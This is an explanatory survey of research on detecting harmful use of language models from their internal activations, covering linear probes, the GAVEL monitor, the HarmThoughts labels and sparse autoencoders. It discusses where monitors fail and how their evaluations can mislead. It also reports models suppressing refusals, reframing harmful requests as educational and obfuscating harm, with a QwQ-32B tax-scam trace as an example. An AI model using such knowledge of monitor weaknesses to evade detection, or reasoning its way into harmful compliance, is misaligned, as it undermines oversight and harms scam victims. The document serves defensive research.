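# Detecting harmful behaviour in language models from interpretable features of their activations, across languages and model families

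## What activations are and how harm is read from them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. In doing so it produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which users never see. Researchers and AI companies train small detectors on these numbers to catch harmful use of a model, such as a request for help with a scam or a reply that threatens the reader. Some detectors give a single score for "harm", while others look for named parts of it, such as "making a threat" or "asking for payment details", and raise an alarm when certain parts occur together. Most of these detectors are built from English texts, and activations differ between models, so a detector that works well for one language and model may fail for another.

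### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) the vector usually has between 3,000 and 8,000 entries, as Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues note in *GAVEL* (2026), their account of a monitoring system of the same name. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often thirty or more, and each layer adds to it twice. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write the two additions out. If x is a token's vector as it enters a layer, then

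x′ = x + a

x″ = x′ + m

where a is the output of the layer's attention module and m the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens: in "the film she shot", it is how "film" can affect the vector for "shot". The MLP transforms each token's vector on its own. The result, x″, enters the next layer. Because each module only adds to the vector, it behaves like a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

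An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. It may come from the residual stream or from the attention or MLP output, both of which are added to that stream. Rozenfeld and colleagues' detectors found on average 95.5% of the examples they should have found when trained on attention outputs, against 82.3% when trained on MLP outputs. Weng and colleagues compared the two outputs in 36 versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Averaged over layers, attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better in every version, and the gap was widest in the early layers. This is plausibly because harm usually lies in how words combine, and attention is the step that combines them. Much of the literature still uses the residual stream because it contains both outputs.

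### From an activation to a score

The simplest detector needs little more than averages. One runs a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless texts through the model, records the activation for each at the same layer, and subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful mean. Dividing the result by its own length leaves a vector of length 1, the difference-of-means direction:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

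The score of a new text x is the projection of its activation h(x) onto the direction v, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products: s(x) = h(x) · v. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) computes this score from the activation at the last token of the prompt and calls it the harmfulness score.

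Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Three harmful texts have activations (4, 4), (3, 6) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5). Three harmless texts have activations (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful texts score 5.6, 6.6 and 7.0, and the harmless ones score 0.8, 1.2 and 2.2. A natural threshold is 3.9, halfway between the two groups' mean scores. A new text at (2, 4) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 and is flagged as harmful, while one at (3, 2) scores 3.4 and is not.

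A linear probe goes a step further and learns its weights. In its usual form, logistic regression, it outputs

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is close to 1 on harmful examples and close to 0 on harmless ones. The language model stays unchanged. If training gave w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −7.8, the text at (2, 4) would get p = σ(1.0) = 0.73 and the text at (3, 2) would get p = σ(−1.0) = 0.27. These weights point in the same direction as v, but training can also produce a different direction. Unlike a difference of means, logistic regression can give less weight to an entry that varies widely between texts for reasons unrelated to harm.

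Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider programme in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which argued for studying what whole activation vectors represent, whereas most interpretability research had analysed networks neuron by neuron. They derived a "reading vector" for Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions by taking the main axis of variation among the differences between paired activations. The vector classified new instructions as harmful or benign with over 90% accuracy, even when they added an adversarial suffix that got the model to comply with most harmful requests.

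A difference of means needs so few examples because it captures "whatever linear signal best separates the two conditions" (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026), and that signal might be trivial. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed that the prompts in one standard harmful set all end in a full stop, while most of those in the harmless set do not. He removed the punctuation because a detector of full stops would have looked nearly perfect.

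The direction also depends on how one summarises the activations of a text's tokens. One can use the last token's activation, average over all tokens, or keep the largest value each entry reaches anywhere in the text. In four small instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer found that the last-token and largest-value directions at the same layer were about 73° apart (90° would mean no overlap). Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to activations taken by the other method. It is therefore safer to speak of a harm direction for a given layer and method than of a single harm direction for the whole model.

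### Why use activations as well as text

An alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a second language model that checks the first model's inputs and outputs. Text monitors can be accurate, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service. A probe instead reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed. The paper's results informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch cyber misuse.

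Probes are also fast. A probe can produce a score at every token, so it can stop a harmful answer halfway through. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Beam, a model from their company Reflection AI. They compared it with a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3, using transcripts in which an AI agent carries out computing tasks. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%. The gap is large, but the probe was trained on over a million labelled passages. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier work, probes on their own tended to do worse than text monitors.

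Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that activations can reveal harm even when an attacker paraphrases or disguises a request to look innocent, because the model must still compute something about its meaning in order to help. How far this holds has to be tested. Kramár and colleagues found that probes were fragile whenever inputs differed from the training data, especially when the inputs were much longer.

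### Harmful request, harmful response, refusal

"Harm" can refer to what the user asked for or to what the model wrote, and a good detector of one may be a poor detector of the other. A detector can also target refusal, meaning whether the model declined the request. A refusal is normally harmless, but a model can also respond harmlessly without refusing, for example by giving vague or useless advice in response to a bad request. It can also refuse an innocent request. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a text classifier for moderation, accordingly treats the safety of a text and refusal as separate tasks, and the classifier marks a response as safe whenever it detects a refusal.

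*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model replied, "I can't fulfill that request." A probe for harmful requests gave 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses, using only the prompt, gave 0.069. Both were right, since the request was harmful and the model refused it. The first score would have been badly wrong as a forecast of the model's behaviour.

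Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. They read the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction a few tokens later, at the end of the formatted prompt.

If an annotator labels a whole conversation "harmful", any polite refusal in it is also labelled harmful, and a probe trained on those labels learns to flag refusals. Alfano and colleagues avoided this by splitting each conversation into passages and labelling each passage separately.

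### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose the two-dimensional example also includes a harmless text at (2, 6), perhaps a history question about a famous poisoning, which scores 6.0. With the threshold at 3.9, the detector flags all three harmful texts and one of the four harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 6.3 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses one harmful text.

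AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The example now has twelve harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful item scores higher in eleven of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. Llorente-Saguer tested a published 9-billion-parameter safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94. At the threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 30% of harmful ones. A service with millions of harmless conversations a day needs a threshold at least that strict.

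False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and one conversation in 1,000 breaks the rules. Among 100,000 conversations, the detector flags 95 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 95 / (95 + 999), or about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to about 49%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to about 90%. Raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% would hardly help. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives almost the same figure for fraud detection. If attacks make up 0.1% of interactions, a system that stops 90% of them and interrupts 1% of honest users has a precision of 8.3%. AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not change with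 the proportion of harmful items.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on how common harm is, because precision does. The detector above has an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that is half harmful, but only 0.16 on the traffic with one violation per 1,000. An F1 score therefore means little unless one knows what share of the test set is harmful.

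A small test can also understate a detector's false positive rate. If a detector flags none of 500 harmless items, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, if one item in 1,000 were a violation, most alarms would be false. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial moderation service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). It accounts for this uncertainty by calculating precision from the pessimistic end of each error margin, for assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

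Averages can also conceal differences between languages, so researchers often group languages into resource tiers according to how much text is available for training. Developers rarely publish what their models trained on. Aziz and colleagues therefore use each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a stand-in:

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in the study |
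|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium | 0.1–1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The tiers measure web text and not speakers, which is why Hindi ranks below Dutch.

### From one score to named factors

When harm is rare, most alarms are false, so it matters what a detector confuses with harm. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that detectors trained on broad collections of misuse learn the topic along with the offence, so one trained on hate speech will flag ordinary discussions of ethnic cultures. They trained a classifier on activations from whole categories of misuse and tested it on harmless conversations close to each category. It wrongly flagged 35% of the conversations close to phishing, while their own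 system, which looks for combinations of narrower factors, flagged almost none. Phishing was the classifier's worst category, and its average over all nine was 7%. A language model wrote all the conversations, so the gap might be different on real traffic.

There is some evidence that a single score is also too coarse for what happens inside the model. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary on the forum LessWrong of work by Zhao and colleagues, reports that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, which may still be consistent with this. The 11 kinds include refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear, and the refusals on safety grounds clustered together.

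Named factors also make policy easier to adjust. A chatbot for tax advice has to discuss taxes, so "taxation" alone should never set off an alarm, but "taxation" together with "threat" is the pattern of a caller posing as the tax authority. An operator with a detector for each factor can change which combinations set off an alarm, whereas changing the policy behind a single harm score requires collecting new examples and training again. When an alarm goes off, a moderator can check whether it is justified by looking at the words where "threat" and "taxation" each appeared, information that a single score such as 0.97 doesn't provide.

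Such factors come from two main sources. People can define them in advance and train a classifier to detect them, as Rozenfeld and colleagues do with what they call cognitive elements. Alternatively, a sparse autoencoder can supply candidate factors, which people then name. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, out of the many thousands it has learned.

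## Factors named in advance

GAVEL monitors models for 23 cognitive elements, which Rozenfeld and colleagues named before recording any activations. An element is a unit of behaviour that a person can recognise. It can be something the model does, an instruction it gives the user, a manner it adopts or a topic it discusses. Each token can have no elements, one or several. In "pay today or the tax office will have you arrested", some tokens could reasonably have "threaten", "taxation" and "send or transfer" at once.

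| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Directives to the user | buy; click or enter; download or install; go somewhere; grant or approve; provide or give; send or transfer |
| Model tasks | create content; build trust; craft SQL queries (SQL is a language for querying databases) |
| Model behaviours | engage emotionally; threaten; spread hate speech; masquerade as human; sycophantic; conspiratorial |
| Topics | taxation; incorrect SQL syntax; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnoracial identity |

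Each element has a one-line definition. "Payment tools" covers gift cards, cryptocurrency, wire transfers and payment apps, and "build trust" means an attempt to create false credibility or rapport. The published definition of "go somewhere" repeats the one for "download or install", apparently a copying error. Most elements are harmless alone, but "spread hate speech" is not and "threaten" rarely is, so these two already come close to a violation.

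### How narrow an element should be

If elements are too narrow, an operator needs a separate one for every variant of hate speech, and the rules become unmanageable. If they are too broad, they cause the same false alarms as general misuse categories. In their conference slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues describe an element as a "mid-level behavioral unit", which is fair but gives little help in deciding whether a particular element is too narrow or too broad.

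They advise designers to start with one concrete misuse, such as automating a financial scam over the phone, rather than an umbrella category such as "all phone scams". The designer then picks the few activities and topics that the scam involves, such as "masquerade as human", "threaten" and "payment tools", and writes a rule that combines them. Repeating this for nine kinds of misuse produced the 23 elements.

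Some elements are worth including because several rules use them. "Create content" appears in the rules for phishing, racist material, anti-LGBTQ material and election content. The two SQL elements are used only to detect SQL injection, an attack that inserts unauthorised commands into a database query.

Rozenfeld and colleagues later added a rule to catch a model that secretly promotes a medical service while appearing to give neutral health advice. The rule used five elements ("healthcare", "being deceptive", "promoting", "build trust" and "role playing"), of which only "build trust" was on the original list. A shared vocabulary saves work only if new misuses mostly reuse old elements, and this one did not, though one case proves little. To reduce the labour, the GAVEL project includes a tool in which language models propose elements and rules from a plain description of the misuse, write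 the example texts and check the results.

### Writing examples and eliciting the element

For each element, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write an excitation dataset, a set of short texts that each exhibit the element. One example for "threaten" is "You will regret this unless you pay me." Each element has 300 texts, for a total of 6,900. People could also write these texts by hand. The texts aren't specific to one model, so an operator can run them through a different one, as the researchers did with four.

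The obvious next step is to feed each text to the monitored model and record its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tried this and found the activations only weakly tied to the intended element. That is unsurprising, because the activations for a threatening sentence also reflect its grammar, its subject and the words likely to follow. They therefore borrowed an idea from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering and wrapped each text in an instruction:

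Think about ⟨element⟩ while revising the following: ⟨text⟩

The model then writes a revised version of the text, and the detector trains on the activations of the tokens in that revision.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared this prompt with two simpler methods: feeding the text in unchanged, and asking for a revision without naming the element. The full prompt gave the most accurate detectors. The comparison with the plain revision request is more informative because the model is writing in both cases, not just processing a finished text, so naming the element must itself improve accuracy.

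Every token in a revised threat gets the label "threaten", including the commas, so the training labels are noisy. The element's name also matters more than it would in an ordinary annotation scheme, because it goes into the prompt. For example, "Incorrect SQL syntax" is defined to include conditions that are always true, such as 1=1, which attackers use in SQL injection but which are syntactically correct. A model told to think about incorrect syntax may represent typing errors more strongly than SQL injection.

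The detector may also learn to recognise the instruction itself, because attention can carry a trace of "think about making threats" into the activations of the revised text. The instruction is absent when the system monitors a real conversation. GAVEL's detectors still work on conversations without it, so they must have learned more than this trace, but the trace could partly explain why the prompt raises accuracy on the excitation texts.

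### From activations to 23 probabilities

For each token, GAVEL takes the attention output at a block of consecutive layers and joins these vectors end to end. In Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the block runs from layer 13 to layer 26. If a⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's attention output at layer l, the detector receives

r = [a⁽¹³⁾, a⁽¹⁴⁾, …, a⁽²⁶⁾]

Each of these 14 vectors has 4,096 entries, so r has 14 × 4,096 = 57,344. Many other methods average over layers, which can cancel out a signal that points one way in layer 14 and another way in layer 25. Stacking avoids this but makes the input 14 times as long.

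GAVEL's detector is a recurrent network with three layers of 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU layer processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary vector forward, using learned gates to set how much of the old summary to keep. The network takes segments of five tokens and outputs 23 probabilities, one for each element. It is much smaller than Mistral-7B, and Rozenfeld and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 1%. But because its input is so long, it has tens of millions of weights, whereas a linear probe for all 23 elements would need about 1.3 million. Their ablations vary the input but not the classifier, so it is unclear how much the GRU adds.

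Training uses 80% of the texts, or 240 per element, and keeps the rest for validation. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each element as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the elements, p is the predicted probability of an element, and y is 1 if the element is labelled present and 0 otherwise. Suppose there were only three elements, "threaten", "taxation" and "buy", and the detector gave 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 for a token from a threat. The loss would be −ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 − ln 0.7 = 0.69. Training reduces the loss by raising the first probability and lowering the other two.

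The training data contain no harmless conversations, which Rozenfeld and colleagues consider an advantage because nobody has to collect them. It also means that every token in training carried exactly one element, although tokens with none must be common in ordinary use. This may be part of why GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the ordinary conversations from one public dataset.

Rozenfeld and colleagues set the thresholds for turning probabilities into decisions using 20 checked conversations per element and 50 held-out conversations from each misuse category. Although the detector never trains on phishing conversations as such, the system they tested needed some for calibration. An operator who adds a rule for a new misuse may therefore have to collect a few examples of it.

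### Attention outputs and middle layers

Attention outputs outperform activations from the MLP's hidden layer by about 13 percentage points on average, but the advantage varies across categories.

| Category | True positives, MLP | True positives, attention | False positives, MLP | False positives, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election content | 99 | 99 | 2 | 1 |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 95 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
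| Phishing | 85 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Racism | 31 | 100 | 6 | 9 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 88 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Romance scam | 90 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| E-commerce scam | 79 | 89 | 47 | 14 |
| SQL injection | 98 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax authority scam | 76 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| General harmless data | – | – | 20.4 | 1.0 |

Racism alone accounts for about half of the difference. Without it, the averages are 95% and 89%. The MLP version was better for SQL injection. The strongest evidence for using attention outputs is probably in the last row, where false alarms on general harmless data fall from 20.4% to 1.0%. A monitor that flagged a fifth of ordinary traffic would be useless, however much harmful behaviour it detected.

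According to the paper's appendix, the MLP figures come from the module's inner layer, which is about four times as wide as the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The MLP detector therefore had a much longer input but no more training texts, so overfitting may explain some of its extra errors. The ablation also leaves out the residual stream itself, which most other work uses. Still, Weng and colleagues' comparison gave a result in the same direction.

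To choose which layers to use, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained detectors on four blocks of consecutive layers in Mistral-7B. Detectors trained on layers 13 to 26 of the model's 32 did best both at recognising elements and at separating misuse from similar harmless conversations. This fits earlier findings that middle-to-late layers represent abstract concepts well. Because the comparison used the same nine misuse categories that the system was built to catch, the chosen block may suit those categories a little better than others.

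### Detecting several elements at once

Each excitation text is labelled with only one element, even when it plainly contains more. "You will regret this unless you pay me" is both a threat and a demand for money, but its label marks "threaten" as present and the other 22 elements, including "send or transfer", as absent. Training therefore penalises the detector for detecting the demand.

Rozenfeld and colleagues chose single labels because there are far too many combinations of elements to write texts for them all (23 elements already form 253 pairs), and because separate datasets are easier to share. They report that the detector still picks up overlapping elements. It can do so because each element has its own probability and the probabilities need not add up to 1, so a high value for "threaten" does not force down the value for "taxation". It probably also helps that most texts for an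 element do not overlap with any given other element, and that each threshold can be set low enough to catch a weakened signal.

The main evidence is a figure of 54%. The main text describes it as the share of *detected malicious* conversations in which at least one token had several active elements, but the appendix describes it as the share of *all* conversations in the evaluation set. For each category, the main evaluation had 100 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones. If the appendix is right, at least about 45% of the harmless conversations must have had such a token, even if every misuse conversation did. That is possible, since the harmless conversations were designed to resemble the misuse, and a real customer-service chat can involve payment and personal information together. But the 54% would then be weak evidence about harmful behaviour.

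On either reading, the figure shows that the detector often reports several elements for one token, but not that the reports are correct. To check that, people would have to label the elements in individual tokens and compare their labels with the detector's. The detector would also report two elements together if it could not tell them apart. In the paper's example of a romance scam, "engage emotionally" and "build trust" rise on the same words, and their definitions overlap, since affection and compliments are ways of building rapport.

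In GAVEL's experiments, the rules usually applied to the whole conversation, so a threat in one message and a mention of tax in another were enough to trigger the rule for tax scams. Because the rules can work without the detector separating elements within a token, their good results are weak evidence that it can do so.

### A vocabulary built from reasoning traces

Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, instead built their vocabulary from reasoning traces, the working-out that some models write before a final answer. The traces came from four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, that had at least partly complied with harmful requests. The researchers noted recurring behaviours in 691 sentences from 13 traces, then merged or redefined them until they had 16. Each sentence gets exactly one label.

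| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Disabling safety | refusal suppression; constraint reframing; performative safety |
| Enabling compliance | intent rationalisation; persona adoption |
| Executing harm | task decomposition; domain knowledge synthesis; harmful verification; challenge engineering |
| Concealing harm | obfuscation |
| Safety-preserving | risk acknowledgement; safe alternative; compliance check |
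| Neutral | intent assessment; ethical deliberation; filler |

Much of the work was writing rules for borderline cases. Reasoning about why a user wants something is intent assessment, while settling on an innocent explanation in order to help is intent rationalisation. Recognising that a request is harmful and continuing anyway is refusal suppression, while denying the harm, for instance by calling the request educational, is constraint reframing. A workaround that makes a harmful plan succeed is challenge engineering, and one that keeps the culprit from getting caught is obfuscation.

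HarmThoughts' vocabulary has little in common with GAVEL's. In one annotated trace, a user had asked QwQ-32B for the script of a phone scam by a fake tax officer. A sentence about frightening the victim with arrest or fines is labelled "domain knowledge synthesis", and one suggesting gift cards as an untraceable payment method is labelled "obfuscation". GAVEL's closest elements are "threaten" and "payment tools". Later sentences describe the script as a fictional example for educational purposes ("constraint reframing") and suggest that the user might be a writer ("intent rationalisation"). GAVEL has no element for either step, and HarmThoughts has no label for tax, threats or payments. A monitor could use both GAVEL's elements, which describe the subject of a text and what it does to its reader, and HarmThoughts' labels, which describe how a trace moves from a harmful request to compliance.

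People can apply the HarmThoughts labels fairly consistently. Two groups of four annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 and 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators had passed a screening test that a third of the candidates failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then labelled the full set of 56,931 sentences. Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each label occurred in the human and machine annotations and found the proportions very similar, but a model could match these proportions while labelling many individual sentences wrongly.

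Some labels also depend on what comes later. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is labelled risk acknowledgement if a refusal follows, but performative safety if the model goes on to help. In the models studied here, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. A detector that uses this sentence's activations can therefore get the label right only to the extent that the outcome is already predictable.

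### How distinct the behaviours are inside a model

Kakkar and colleagues tested whether the 16 behaviours have separate directions in activation space. They averaged the activations over each sentence, computed a direction for each behaviour by contrasting it with all the others, and compared pairs of directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions for refusal suppression and risk acknowledgement were nearly perpendicular from the early layers on, although these behaviours often occur next to each other. The directions for domain knowledge synthesis and obfuscation were also nearly perpendicular. Kakkar and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish between kinds of harmful behaviour.

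Perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this, because almost any two unrelated vectors are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. QwQ-32B's activations have 5,120 entries, and the cosine similarity of two random vectors of that length is typically around 0.01. An estimate made mostly of noise would also look nearly perpendicular, and refusal suppression is one of the harder directions to estimate because it has only 296 sentences in the whole dataset. Two directions can also be far apart but largely interchangeable, as Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions were.

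Classification is a better test, and the results are mixed. Kakkar and colleagues trained linear probes to assign one of the 16 labels and scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all labels. The probes reached 0.46 to 0.50 in the four models, while always guessing the most common label would give about 0.04. Simple differences of means reached 0.30 to 0.42. The activations therefore contain information about the behaviours, but the probes scored much higher, above 0.85, when they only had to separate harmful sentences from the rest. The correct label was among a probe's top five choices about 97% of the time, but the five most common labels cover 80% of all sentences. Each score comes from whichever layer and module worked best.

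The labels explain only part of the linear probes' errors. A text classifier based on the 3-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.64 after training on the same annotations, so the sentences contain information that the probes did not extract. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no comparable figure for GAVEL's elements. They report how well their rules catch misuse, but not how often each element is right in a real conversation.

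### Authors' choices and machine-written texts

A detector for named factors can find only the factors someone has named. GAVEL's list includes none for weapons, drugs or self-harm, because none of the nine misuses required them. Kakkar and colleagues acknowledge that new ways of manipulating a model may produce behaviours outside their 16. The definitions also contain judgements that reasonable people disagree about, such as when agreement becomes "sycophantic" or a suspicion "conspiratorial". Rozenfeld and colleagues reply that written definitions at least make such judgements visible, and that users can choose which elements to use and rewrite those they disagree with. This is an advantage over a single harm score, although changing a definition means writing new examples and retraining the detector.

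GAVEL's developers hope that a community will extend its list of factors, as security specialists do with shared rules for detecting network intrusions and malware. But SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, a brief report linked to GAVEL's presentation at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, still described the system as a research project.

A more immediate concern is that GPT-4.1 wrote both GAVEL's excitation datasets and the conversations that tested it, though GPT-5 checked the conversations. If GPT-4.1 has a characteristic way of writing threats, a detector could learn that style and do well in the test without recognising threats by human scammers. The revision step offers some protection, because the detector trains on the monitored model's own rewording of GPT-4.1's text. Tests on texts from three outside datasets are also encouraging, but they used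 new elements from the automatic tool and measured only how much harm the system caught. It detected 91% to 98% of the items on politics, race and homophobia, and 76% of those on phishing. Without false positive rates for the same datasets, it is unclear how much of this is due to accurate elements and how much to a detector that flags too readily.

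## Factors discovered with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate factors by training on activations without labels. People then work out what each learned direction responds to. This saves writing hundreds of example texts for every factor, but nobody chooses which factors the SAE will find.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

Individual entries of an activation make poor factors because one entry often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with others. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

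Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation strength of one SAE feature, and a feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a sum of directions weighted by their strengths, plus a fixed offset. The standard training loss, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives it, has two terms:

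L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The penalty grows with the total strength of all features, so training pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose activations had two entries and an SAE had learned three directions, "taxation" (1, 0), "threat" (0, 1) and "tax scam" (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3 × "taxation" + 4 × "threat" and 5 × "tax scam", so either version reconstructs it without error. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. The "threat" feature would then be inactive, and an operator watching only that feature would miss the threat.

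L1 training makes all strengths slightly too small, because lowering the strength of "tax scam" from 5 to 4.95, for example, reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. If the encoder in the example uses the three directions as its weights, the activation (3, 5) gets the scores 3, 5 and 5.8. With k = 1, only the 5.8 is kept, and the decoder returns (3.48, 4.64). A detector that reads only the features can't use the difference between this output and the original activation.

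*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes TopK SAEs that the developers of the Qwen models released for seven of those models, with two SAEs for every layer. For Qwen3-8B, each SAE turns the 4,096 entries of the residual stream into about 65,000 features. In one of each layer's two SAEs, at most 50 features fire on any token, and in the other, at most 100.

### Labels from the strongest examples

After training, each feature has a number but no name. To name a feature, researchers run a large collection of texts through the model, gather passages on which the feature fires strongly, and ask a language model what they have in common. For example, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", and so evidently responds to typos.

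In a second step, a language model reads the label and some texts, and predicts where and how strongly the feature will fire. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety features in the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, used this score to compare labels written by three models. The average was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. The researchers treat a feature as understandable if its label scores above 0.2, which 80% of DeepSeek-R1's labels did. This threshold is low, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in strength.

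Scoring also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Weng, Zheng and colleagues split each text into eight segments and had the model predict only whether the feature fires in each. This cut the amount of generated text by about 55%, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with the token-by-token ones.

### Ranking features by how often they fire

One can build a detector without reading any labels. *Qwen-Scope* does so by running toxic and clean texts through a model and counting how often each feature fires in each group. A feature counts as firing on a text if its strength exceeds zero at any token. Its score is the difference between the two frequencies:

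Δ = P(fires | toxic) − P(fires | clean)

The calculation is easy to follow with invented numbers for three features and 2,000 texts of each kind:

| Feature | Fires on toxic texts | Fires on clean texts | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: insults | 1,240 (62%) | 100 (5%) | 0.57 |
| B: informal style | 1,900 (95%) | 1,700 (85%) | 0.10 |
| C: a rare slur | 200 (10%) | 0 (0%) | 0.10 |

Feature B fires on more toxic texts than A does, but it scores far lower because it fires on most clean texts too.

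The Qwen team applied this to Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For English, they used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to choose features and kept 500 of each for testing. They flagged a text if any of the top one, two, five or ten features fired. In both models, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90, and using more than a few features helped little. The best layers were in the middle and later parts of the models.

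An F1 of 0.90 is good for a method that trains no classifier, but half of the test set was toxic. If precision and recall were both 0.90 on that set, the detector would flag 10% of clean texts. At that rate, if only one text in 1,000 were toxic, fewer than 1% of the flagged texts would be toxic. Toxic language also often contains recognizably toxic words, unlike the polite phone scams that GAVEL has to detect.

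The 0.90 also slightly overstates the method's performance, because it comes from whichever layer did best on the test texts. Qwen-Scope describes a way to choose the layer beforehand, which is to find the highest Δ of any feature at each layer, called top1-diff, and use the layer where it is largest. If the best feature at layer 12 has a Δ of 0.41 and the best at layer 20 has 0.57, one uses layer 20. In the comparisons for English, Russian, French and Chinese, the layer chosen this way was usually the best one on the test texts or close to it.

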